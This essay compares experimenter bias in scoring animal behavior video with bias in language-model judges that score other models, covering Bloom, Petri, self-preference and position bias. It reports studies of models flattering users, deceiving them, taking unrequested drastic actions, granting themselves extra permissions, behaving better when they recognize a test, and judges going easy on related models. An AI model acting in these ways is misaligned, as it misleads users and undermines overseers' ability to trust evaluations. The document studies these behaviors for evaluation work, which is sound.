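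Many researchers do not follow this advice. In the review of motion-sensor studies, 56 of 119 papers (47%) tested their models only on randomly split data, and just 23 (19%) used held-out individuals. Random splitting rose from 40% of papers in 2013–2018 to 50% in 2019–2024. Video researchers do it too. *Analysis of Operant Self-administration Behaviors with Supervised Machine Learning*, a 2025 protocol for scoring rats with DeepLabCut and SimBA, splits its labelled data by frame. Its description of "exploring" also includes "curiosity in surroundings", which a labeller has to infer.

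The test videos need to come from every group that the researcher plans to compare, because a classifier can do well on held-out animals and still fail on animals unlike them. The review cites a classifier that was 95.5% accurate on captive foxes but labelled every sample from free-roaming foxes as grooming. Testing it on another captive fox would not have exposed the problem.

Adjusting a model on the same data used to test it makes its accuracy look better than it is. Of the 68 papers in the review that reported any such tuning, only seven did it on data meaningfully independent of both the training and test sets. Even with a properly tuned model, researchers can change a threshold after they see the treatment's effect. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file their analysis plan before they collect data. Castellano Bueno and Elliott, in *Inspiring systematic inclusion of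 individual animal states*, list it among ways to make animal studies easier to replicate. They also warn that researchers rarely report which animals they excluded, although exclusions can skew the data. For automated scoring, researchers should therefore specify in the plan how poor the tracking has to be before they drop a video.

These percentages come from sensors worn by animals and may differ for video. The reviewers also did not record whether the people who labelled the data were blind to the animals' groups. The closest evidence is the low rate of reported blinding in animal behavior journals generally, which gives little reason to assume labellers are usually blind.

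The time needed for labelling probably explains some of the gap. Sturman's raters took about an hour to label a ten-minute video frame by frame, so having three people label ten test videos would take 30 hours of work in total. Sturman and colleagues published their videos, labels and code, which lets other laboratories benefit from that work. But according to Luxem and colleagues, researchers rarely make the full set of videos from a published study accessible, and they often describe their analysis methods vaguely.

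### How people change the behavior itself

These safeguards concern the record of behavior, but people can also change the behavior itself, for example by handling the treated mice more gently than the controls. Blinding the people who label the video would not prevent this, so the people who handle the animals need to be blinded too.

A person may affect the animals just by being in the room. The Scientist reported that Jeffrey Mogil, a pain researcher at McGill University, and his colleagues had confirmed the laboratory folklore that the presence of male experimenters stresses mice. Castellano Bueno and Elliott list handling, housing and the presence of observers among the conditions that can alter an animal's emotional state and so its response to an experiment.

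In the *Shank2* study, results differed between sites even though the test chambers and software were identical. By EthoVision's scores, rats of both genotypes reared less at Roche than at the other two sites, and normal rats walked more at Pfizer. The experimenter stayed out of the room at Groningen, sat behind a screen at Pfizer and was present at Roche. Staff picked the rats up by the tail at two sites and by the body at the third. The sites also differed in bedding, food and noise, and the test chamber at Roche was more than five times as bright, so the data can't show which of these differences mattered. *Laboratory conditions matter* (2026) studied how mice fare in different kinds of group housing. Its most persistent finding was that the results depended strongly on the laboratory, even though the mice had the same origin and age and the four laboratories used identical equipment and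 procedures.

Differences between sites make results harder to replicate. They can also bias a study that tests its controls at one site and its treated animals at another, but they do not by themselves create a false treatment effect if each site tests both groups and handles them the same way.

One response is to record animals in their home cage. Researchers then do not have to carry a mouse to an unfamiliar arena or stay to watch it, and they can collect data at night, when mice are active. *General Instructions for Using the IntelliCage with Mice* (2026), a guide to one such system, lists all of these advantages.

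Gilland (2025), in *Fostering Replicability in Preclinical Research*, describes a large test of whether home-cage recording reduces the influence of the laboratory. Three research sites housed male and female mice of three genetic backgrounds under standardized conditions for nine weeks. Cameras recorded the mice continuously, producing 24,758 hours of video with about three mice in view on average, and software measured their activity. If home-cage recording reduces the laboratory's influence, genetic differences should explain most of the variation in activity, and the site should explain little.

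When the researchers combined the data over 24-hour periods, genotype explained more than 80% of the variance. Genetic differences were easiest to detect early in the night, when mice are active. Unexplained variation was greater during working hours, when researchers normally run their tests. To give replicable results, short daytime studies would have needed far more animals than recordings of ten days or more.

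This design is a strong test of whether results replicate, because the sites ran the same study with the same kinds of mice. It provides weaker evidence that people caused the daytime noise, because mice sleep for much of the day, which leaves less activity to measure and makes the effect of a small disturbance proportionally larger. Comparing weekdays with weekends, when fewer staff are around, would help separate the two explanations. The three genetic backgrounds may also differ far more than a mutant differs from its normal littermates, in which case genotype would explain less of the variance in a typical experiment. Gilland's account is a blog post from the Jackson Laboratory, which developed the recording system, and the scientific paper was still in preparation when the post appeared.

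An earlier, independent study supports this but suggests a limit. *IntelliCage*, a review of that system, describes an experiment in which laboratories in Stockholm, Hamburg, Zürich and Rome simultaneously tested 288 mice from one supplier, belonging to two inbred strains and a cross between them. One strain was clearly the most active at night, and the strains ranked in the same order in every laboratory, but each strain's activity level could vary between laboratories. A laboratory could therefore trust a comparison with its own controls more than a comparison with activity levels published elsewhere.

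Home-cage recording reduces contact between people and animals but does not eliminate it. Staff still clean the cages, and in a drug study someone usually has to give injections. If that person knows which syringe holds the drug, their expectations can affect how they handle the mouse. That handling can change the mouse's behavior, and accurate recording does not remove the resulting bias.

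## How experimenters' choices shape a language model's verdicts on other models

Some researchers now score animal video with vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. A researcher writes a definition of each behavior, as in an ethogram for human observers, and the model applies the definitions to the video. This avoids having to choose a speed threshold or label hours of training video. AI researchers use language models in much the same way to score the traits of other language models. In both fields, the wording of the instructions can affect the result.

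### Labelling mice from written definitions

Goulart, Shuler and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Use of Vision Language Model Driven Extraction of Mouse Behavior*, used Qwen2.5-VL, an open-source vision-language model, without further training to score the behavior of mice that had learned to associate a chamber with a threat. Because the model tracked time poorly in long videos, they cut the videos into one-second clips and had it label each clip as freezing, fleeing, or exploring/grooming.

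When the prompt only listed the labels, the model's F1 scores were moderate for exploring/grooming and poor for freezing, and it missed fleeing entirely. Adding definitions improved the scores for exploring/grooming and, slightly, for freezing. The model detected fleeing only when the researchers added a few labelled clips to the prompt. It did best when they gave it definitions, examples and every frame of the clip as a separate image, because it otherwise sampled only some of the frames.

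Only 21 of the 3,240 seconds of labelled video show fleeing, so detecting or missing one of them changes the recall for fleeing by almost five percentage points. The researchers also compared every version on this same video, which probably makes the best-scoring version look better than it would on new video.

A written definition can work like a threshold but is harder to inspect. Goulart and colleagues' paper defines freezing as a lack of all movement except breathing, but their prompt requires "absolutely no visible movement" and rules out freezing if anything moves in any frame, with no exception for breathing. A model that followed this rule exactly would never report freezing in a video sharp enough to show the mouse breathing. The model did detect freezing, so either the breathing was too faint to see or the model did not follow the rule exactly. There is no such doubt about how BehaviorDEPOT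 applied its limit of 0.59 cm per second.

In *BehaviorVLM*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) also let models name the behaviors. A clustering program first cuts videos of three mice into many short clips. A vision-language model labels each clip and describes the mouse's posture, movement and contact with others. A language model then merges neighboring clips with similar descriptions and names each merged group. With MoSeq and B-SOiD, people still name the behaviors and can unknowingly choose names that suit a hypothesis.

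The language model works only from the descriptions and can't check them against the video, so if the first model describes a chase as exploration, the second can't detect the mistake. The labels can also carry an interpretation that no person chose. Ke and colleagues give "exploring" as an example of a label, but Reiske's team avoided that word because it depends on what the observer thinks the animal intends.

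### Matching the parts of the two methods

Suppose a researcher wants to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The researcher gives a set of prompts to the subject model, the language model under test. A second language model, the judge model, scores each transcript using a rubric, which contains written instructions and a scale. The researcher then averages the scores or counts how many reach a cut-off.

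| Scoring an animal | Scoring a language model |
|---|---|
| Animal | Subject model |
| Test chamber and handling | Prompts and simulated situations |
| Video | Transcript |
| Ethogram | Rubric |
| Human observer or classifier | Judge model |
| Threshold | Score cut-off |
| Video that people have labelled | Transcripts that people have scored |

The comparison with animal tracking is weakest at the recording stage. A transcript contains the subject model's replies word for word, so it has no equivalent of a hidden paw or a swapped keypoint. Nearly all possible errors come from choosing the prompts or interpreting the replies.

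Rubrics can be as vague as ethograms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes sycophancy as putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, or giving "excessive praise and validation". The judge model has to decide how much praise is excessive, just as an observer using the mouse ethogram has to decide how small a movement counts as a flinch.

The choice between an average and a cut-off can also decide which subject model looks worse. Suppose one model scores 6 out of 10 on every transcript, while another scores 1 on half of them and 8 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 6 against 4.5. But with a cut-off of 7, the first counts as showing the trait in none of its transcripts and the second in half. An average is better suited to measuring constant mild flattery, and a cut-off to measuring serious cases.

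### How Bloom scores a trait

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that builds and runs a test from a written description of a trait. The researcher supplies the description, chooses the models and settings, and can add example transcripts. One model expands the description and invents scenarios meant to bring out the trait. A model then holds a conversation with the subject model, playing the user and any software the subject model tries to operate. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the subject model showed the trait.

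Bloom's main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured it for 16 subject models on four traits, running a set of 100 conversations three times for each model and trait. Claude Opus 4.1 generated the scenarios, played the user and scored the transcripts.

One of the four traits was delusional sycophancy, such as encouraging a user who believes they can communicate telepathically with a pet. The description covers an AI that "mirrors or validates and exacerbates" a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. This could mean that an AI shows the trait just by playing along, or only if it also makes the beliefs worse. The reading a judge model applies could move many mild cases across the cut-off.

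### Checking Bloom's judge against people

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 traits, after they had settled the judge's instructions. They then had a range of models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Spearman correlation measures how closely two scorers' rankings of the transcripts agree, and 1 means the rankings are identical.

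Rank order can't show that a judge is consistently too harsh, much as ordinary correlation didn't show the extra freezing that Luyten's team found in one chamber. Suppose people score five transcripts 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a judge scores each one two points higher. The correlation is 1, but the elicitation rate rises from 20% to 60%.

The researchers therefore also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most often on the low and high transcripts. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high one. This check is more relevant to the elicitation rate, but the 40 transcripts covered 12 traits, and three or four transcripts per trait are far too few to tell whether the judge is reliable on any one trait. Gupta and colleagues add that the two Claude models probably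 did best partly because the team had refined the instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

The team also tested whether Bloom could detect traits they had deliberately produced. They wrote instructions that made a Claude model show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

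The researchers hid the quirk instructions from the judge and from the model that ran the conversations, which amounts to blind coding. But they used the same description of each quirk to instruct the subject model and to tell Bloom what to look for. The subject model was therefore acting out the definition the judge was using, which should make the trait easier to recognize than one that arose in training. Patel's program had a similar advantage when the person who calibrated it also supplied the scores used to evaluate it.

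Some traits can't be scored blind. One of the four traits in the main tests was self-preferential bias, in which a model that should judge neutrally favors its own work. The scoring model can't recognize this bias without knowing which model it is scoring, so Gupta and colleagues told it.

### Settings that change the subject model's behavior

The settings of a test can affect the subject model's behavior as well as its score, just as handling can affect a mouse's behavior. Gupta and colleagues had four models run conversations from the same scenarios, with Opus 4.1 judging every conversation. One quirk made the subject model grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The quirky and ordinary versions' scores differed by only about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about six when any of the other three models did. A researcher who used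 only GPT-5 could have concluded that the quirk barely existed.

Settings can also change how subject models rank. The team ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias under different settings and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Only the first figure was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few models. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly every setting, so that finding looks solid, but the order of the other three depended on settings that a reader might overlook.

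Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a companion tool that looks for many behaviors instead of measuring one. The researcher writes short instructions, called seeds, for situations to explore. An auditor model improvises a conversation from each seed, and a judge model scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, including deception of users and self-preservation. The judge first picks out relevant quotations, then uses them to justify its scores. Anthropic found that this substantially reduced how many details the judge invented.

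In a pilot test of 14 subject models with 111 seeds, five models each served as both auditor and judge. Each of the 25 auditor-judge pairs produced a score for every seed, for 2,775 scores per subject model. Averaging these scores limits the influence of one unusual judge but can't remove an error that all five share.

Anthropic warns that a model's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many seeds give it no opportunity to show a particular behavior. Suppose a subject model deceives the user in half of the situations where it has an opportunity. Its overall rate is 5% if 10 of 100 seeds offer one, and 20% if 40 do. Comparing two models on the same seeds avoids this problem.

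Even then, the seeds can affect what a difference means. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports an effort to make the scenarios more realistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better. With the new scenarios, several subject models scored lower for unprompted initiative, which means taking drastic actions that nobody asked for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunity to misbehave, which the new scenarios placed later, among routine material. The judge's scores alone could not have shown whether the models had missed the opportunity or had shown more restraint because the situation seemed real.

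The auditor can also rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one test may contain several branches. If the subject model lies in one of four branches, a researcher could report that it lied in that test or that it lied in 25% of the branches. A researcher who counts only the final branch could report that it did not lie, if the lie came earlier. Animal observers make the same kind of choice when they decide whether a brief pause ends a bout of grooming.

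These tools now help developers decide what to report about new models. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to the third-party summary *Petri*, the scores reported for Claude Mythos Preview were averages from three judges made by different companies: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents a version with more than 170 seeds, built with the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

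Two laboratories that both use Petri may measure different things. According to its documentation, safety-research's *Scorers*, users can choose the dimensions, the judge model, the judge's instructions and the top of the scale. Similarly, the laboratories that used VideoFreeze set its motion threshold anywhere from 18 to 150.

### How the choice of judge changes a finding

The effect of these choices on a study's conclusions is easier to measure when people have already labelled the same texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto takes a left-wing or right-wing economic position. They gave each task to 18 language models, using five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels.

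They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels. They counted the model's result as wrong if it showed a significant difference that was absent from the human result, missed one that was present, or reversed its direction. A claim that one subject model is more sycophantic than another also compares two groups of texts, the transcripts from each model.

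The risk that a model would lead to a wrong conclusion ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the weakest, averaged so that hypotheses with and without a real difference counted equally. On one task, even some highly accurate labels, with an F1 of 0.93, led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk, but its labels produced a false difference for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Randomly assigned labels produced one for only about 8%. Errors that are equally common in both groups shrink a difference but rarely create one, so the higher rate suggests that the models often made more errors in one group of texts than in the other.

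Some of these mistakes were near misses. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the result counts as an error even though the two almost agree. The rate of false differences peaked near the 0.05 cut-off, at close to 70%, but it remained high well away from the cut-off, so near misses don't explain all the false differences.

Baumann and colleagues also tested what a researcher could get by trying every model and prompt and keeping the most convenient result. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

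These percentages depend partly on the number of attempts. With 18 models and five prompts, a researcher has 90 opportunities to find a false difference. Even if each had only the usual 5% chance of producing one, and all were independent, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The figures show how easily someone could manufacture a result, but the 31% risk is more relevant to a researcher who picks one good model in good faith.

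Prompts accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the study's statistical analysis could explain. This is weak evidence that prompts hardly matter, because the analysis explained only about 15% of all the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. It also compared broad types of prompt, which differed in detail and in whether they included examples. It did not isolate the effect of rewording a prompt, and Baumann and colleagues note that small changes in wording can drastically alter a model's output.

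The texts came from social science, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the same percentages may not apply to newer judges that score sycophancy. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to register the model and prompts in advance and to report every combination they tried, and this advice applies to those judges too.

### Criteria that change during grading

A grading rubric is hard to settle in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for a problem in grading language models' outputs. People need criteria to grade, but grading helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria also seem to depend on the particular outputs a person has read, so nobody could have written them down beforehand.

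Suppose a researcher starts by counting every compliment as sycophancy. After 20 transcripts, she notices that many compliments are deserved and begins to count only undeserved ones. The new criterion is probably better, but the first 20 scores follow the old one. If those transcripts came from one subject model and the next 20 from another, the change in criterion will look like a difference between the models. Observer drift can create the same false difference.

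Shankar's paper also presents EvalGen, a program that suggests criteria and several ways of checking each one, using either code or a prompt for a judge model. The user grades a sample of outputs, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match the grades. Phobos chooses its freezing settings in much the same way, by comparing them with a person's button presses. In both cases, the selected checks or settings reflect whatever criterion the person was using at the time.

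Researchers can let their criteria develop on one set of transcripts, then freeze the rubric and apply it to a new set. *From judge scores to evidence* (2026), a post by the evaluation software maker TruLens, describes doing this on a small scale. The writer divided human-scored examples into three sets of 24, each with equal numbers of low, middling and high scores, and kept each article in only one set. The writer used the first set to find the judge's worst errors and rewrite the rubric, the second to choose among the new versions, and the third only after freezing the rubric. The judge model and its settings stayed the same throughout.

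On the second set, the writer rejected a rubric that improved the judge's calibration but worsened several measures of agreement. Someone who cared more about calibration could have kept it, so a person using this procedure still has to decide what counts as a better rubric.

A trait's score can also depend on the other dimensions in the rubric. Anthropic's researchers noticed that Petri's judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even when the rubric explicitly ruled that out. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes helped, apparently because the judge could then flag a doubtful transcript without calling it misaligned. Anthropic gives no figures for this effect, but if it is real, two studies could define misalignment identically and still get different scores because one rubric had more dimensions.

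### Correcting a judge's scores

If people score some of the transcripts, a researcher can correct the judge's overall rate with the formula Rogan and Gladen devised for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges that mark answers correct or incorrect, and the arithmetic is the same for a trait that is present or absent.

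Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 for sycophancy, and marks 50% of a subject model's replies as sycophantic. The corrected rate is (0.50 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.60, or 33%.

The accuracy of the correction is limited by the human scores it relies on. If people had scored 100 sycophantic replies and 100 others to measure the judge's errors, the 95% interval around the 33% would run from about 23% to 44%, however many replies the judge scored. Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. It reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, but the 95% intervals were on average 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

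A researcher could instead ignore the judge and have people score a random sample of replies. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using. If its recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected rate can be more precise than the human scores alone, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of replies. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for that task, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another set of tasks, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

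In a similar finding, Baumann and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of around 10% with just 100 human labels and no model labels, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues' method still works if sycophancy is more common in the new replies than in the ones people scored, as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. Both can change when the replies come from different subject models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of error rates for several subject models can bias a comparison between them, or even give it the wrong sign.

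Suppose model A is sycophantic in 30% of its replies and model B in 20%, but B writes so warmly that the judge often marks its merely courteous replies as sycophantic. If the judge's recall is 0.90 for both models but its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, it will mark 30.5% of A's replies and 34% of B's as sycophantic, so B will look worse. As with the scratching mice, correcting both rates with the average specificity would widen the false gap. A researcher who compares 16 subject models, as Gupta and colleagues did, would therefore need people to score transcripts from all 16.

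## Biases that a judge model brings and tracking software does not

A tracking program uses only the pixels in a video, so a file name like "treated_mouse_07" doesn't affect its measurements, even if the researcher expects the drug to make mice calmer. A judge model reads text, so its scores can change if it sees a suggestive file name, a rubric that mentions the expected result, or a transcript in which the subject model gives its own name. A vision-language model that scores mice can be influenced in the same way if its prompt mentions the treatment.

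### Expectations in the prompt

A researcher who begins a rubric with "The new model should be less sycophantic than the old one" gives the judge the kind of information that shifted the veterinary students' scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests the effect of a related hint. A judge scores an answer from 0 to 5 with no background information, with a note that the answer is a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from below the pass mark, so these scores contained no information about the answer. A judge that ignored them would give the same average score each time. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise the judge's independence, so a second judge that sees the first judge's score is a poor check on it.

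The rubric may also contain unintended hints. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether a rubric's wording favors certain scores regardless of the answer the judge is reading. The simplest precaution is to leave the hypothesis out of everything the judge reads.

### Changing only the stated author

Several experiments have kept a text the same and changed only its stated author. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models to score the writing in four documents he had written, from 0 to 10. The file name mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Sergey, Chen or nobody. Each model scored every combination of document and name 152 times, for 10,944 scores.

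| Judge | AI name, compared with "Sergey" or no name | Own family's name, compared with rivals' names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | +0.05 |

These averages are small and show no consistent preference for a judge's own family, but scores for individual documents shifted more. When the file name credited Claude rather than a rival, Sonnet 5.5 scored a book extract 0.56 points lower and an exam answer 0.75 points higher. Four documents are too few to show what causes these swings. Popov also had to put the file names in the prompt because the service he used removed them from uploaded files, and a small follow-up suggested that how the name is delivered changes the effect.

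Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a larger and more consistent effect when the work was labeled as the judge's own. They asked ten models to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then had the same models score the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The elements were already written, so a judge could not recognize its own prose.

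For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections, one made by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They then presented each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, while the actual source made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabeled scores, most judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own and lower when they were labeled as another model's.

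The labels named no company, so a model's reputation can't explain the result. Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Some stated sources matter less than this. When Germani and Spitale (2025) attributed statements to a person, a language model or nobody in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, the evaluating models' average agreement shifted by less than 1%.

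Removing the author's name prevents this bias. A program can replace every model and company name with a neutral code before scoring, and the researchers can keep the key hidden until the scores are final. A few traits, such as lying about one's identity, still require the judge to know which model it is scoring. Even without names, the writing style may be enough to affect a judge.

### Self-preference and real quality

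Self-preference, which Bloom measured as a trait of subject models, can also make a model a biased judge. An early study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, found that language models favored their own text over text by other models or by people. Models that recognized their own text better also preferred it more strongly.

A judge model may give its own text high scores because the text is good. It may also agree with its own answers without recognizing them, because it would answer the question the same way again. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates favoritism from quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for their real quality. If a judge gives its own answer 8 and the gold judgment is 7, only the extra point counts as self-preference.

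*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model to the same question. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time. Only four percentage points could be favoritism, and the rest reflects the difficulty of the questions. According to Chae and colleagues, this work attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty.

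Chae and colleagues' results show how much quality can matter. Before they added labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average advantage fell to 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Including them raised the advantage to 0.18 points, although self-preference was not significant when the researchers let the effect vary by judge.

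Favoritism is harder to dismiss when judges read full answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families compare pairs of one another's answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers, but some judged answers from another model in the same family. The researchers gave an answer 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie, and called the average "support".

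| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family more than the other judges did, and by the same amount. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge almost neutral, because the other judges also liked Qwen's answers and disliked Yi's.

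Human preferences between the answers did not explain the estimated family effect, which was essentially unchanged after accounting for them. The two people who compared the answers did not know which model had written each one. They agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons, which is only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48), so they may have missed smaller differences in quality.

Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Language models assign a probability to each successive word or piece of a word, and by this measure, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that predictability may not cause the favoritism, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more likely to be favored.

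These four families date from 2024, but Popov's second experiment tested newer judges on 90 AI-written texts. When no author was named, GPT-6.1 Sol scored text from its own family 0.34 points higher than its general strictness and the quality of the text would predict, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its family's text 0.55 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored Claude's text 0.28 points lower than predicted. *The Quiet Bundling*, a test of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, found that neither rated its own company's code more favorably. A shared developer is therefore a reason to check for favoritism, but it does not establish the size or even the direction of any bias.

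A judge may also be related to a subject model in ways their names do not reveal. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favored "student" models trained on data the judges had generated. The bias was stronger for smaller students and harder to detect on subjective questions. If a company trains a small model on text from a rival's large one, the large model may be a biased judge of the small one.

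### When a laboratory's model scores its relatives

AI companies often use their own models to evaluate new ones. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), published with the models, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 ran and scored one set of tests comparing two versions of Mythos 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent critique of an earlier card, warns that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

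Favoritism distorts a comparison between models when it creates differential error, meaning that the judge's error is different for each model. Suppose model A has a true average deception score of 3.4 and model B has 3.2. A judge that is half a point too lenient toward both records 2.9 and 2.7, so A still looks worse by 0.2 points. If the judge is lenient only toward A, because A is a related model, it records 2.9 and 3.2, and B looks worse.

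Comparing two Claude models with a Claude judge is therefore less risky than using the same judge to compare Claude with a competitor. The bias may not cancel completely, though, because the judge could favor the Claude model it is more closely related to. The bias also doesn't cancel when a company reports a single model's score as evidence that the model is safe, so a judge that is half a point too lenient makes that score half a point too low.

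Most experiments on self-preference use ratings of quality, and the results may not carry over to ratings of traits. A judge that favors writing by related models might not overlook their lies, especially if the rubric requires evidence from the transcript. The lower feasibility scores in Chae and colleagues' experiment suggest that the direction of the bias may also depend on the trait.

Anthropic reports more direct evidence in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers asked Claude models to score the safety of an AI agent's behavior in transcripts, some of which showed the agent giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed each transcript to either Claude or another company's leading model, but a smaller model that was not among the judges had produced all of them.

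Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a transcript measurably more leniently when told that Claude had written it, especially if the prompt reminded the model that it was Claude too. In Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Anthropic later observed this leniency in Opus 4.7 but found no significant bias in Mythos 5.

These results are reassuring about how the more recent judges respond to a label. They do not show how a judge responds to a related model's style, because Anthropic deliberately avoided testing whether judges could recognize their own work. An average near zero can also result from opposite shifts on different transcripts canceling out, as happened in Popov's experiment.

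A small shift in the average score can matter when researchers count the transcripts that score at or above a cut-off. Popov found that 76% of Sonnet 5.5's scores took one of three values, so a bias mostly changed how often the model gave each one. If favoritism lowers one transcript in ten from 7 to 5, the average falls by 0.2 points, but with Bloom's cut-off of 7, the share of transcripts counted as showing the trait falls by 10 percentage points.

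### Answer order and length

The order of two answers can change a judge model's verdict on which is better. Awuni and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the order changed. For the Gemma judge, the figure was 78.8%.

Random inconsistency can't explain a rate that high. If a judge chooses its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most 50%, the rate for a judge that flips a coin. A judge that always chose the first answer would reverse its verdict every time the answers were swapped.

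The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of transcripts in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This prevents a transcript from winning because of its position, but it discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. Scoring one transcript at a time avoids position bias between transcripts, but *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the order of the score descriptions in a rubric can change the result.

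Some judges also rate longer answers higher, which creates differential error if one subject model writes more than another. The family effect in Awuni and colleagues' data remained after they accounted for length, quality and other differences, so length does not appear to explain it. For trait ratings, a researcher can check whether the ranking of subject models stays the same when the transcripts are of similar length.

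### Judges from several developers

Researchers can limit favoritism by using judges from several companies, as Anthropic did when it had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 independently judge every transcript in its tests for Petri 2.0.

A panel's bias depends on which companies made its judges. *GIM* (2026), a test of reasoning across several subjects, uses five judges, three of which are Google models. If each judge added 0.6 points to answers from its own company's models, the panel's average would rise by 0.36 points for a Google model, 0.12 for an OpenAI or Anthropic model, and not at all for a model from any other company. GIM's narrow scoring criteria may leave less room for favoritism than this example assumes, but the panel is still unbalanced.

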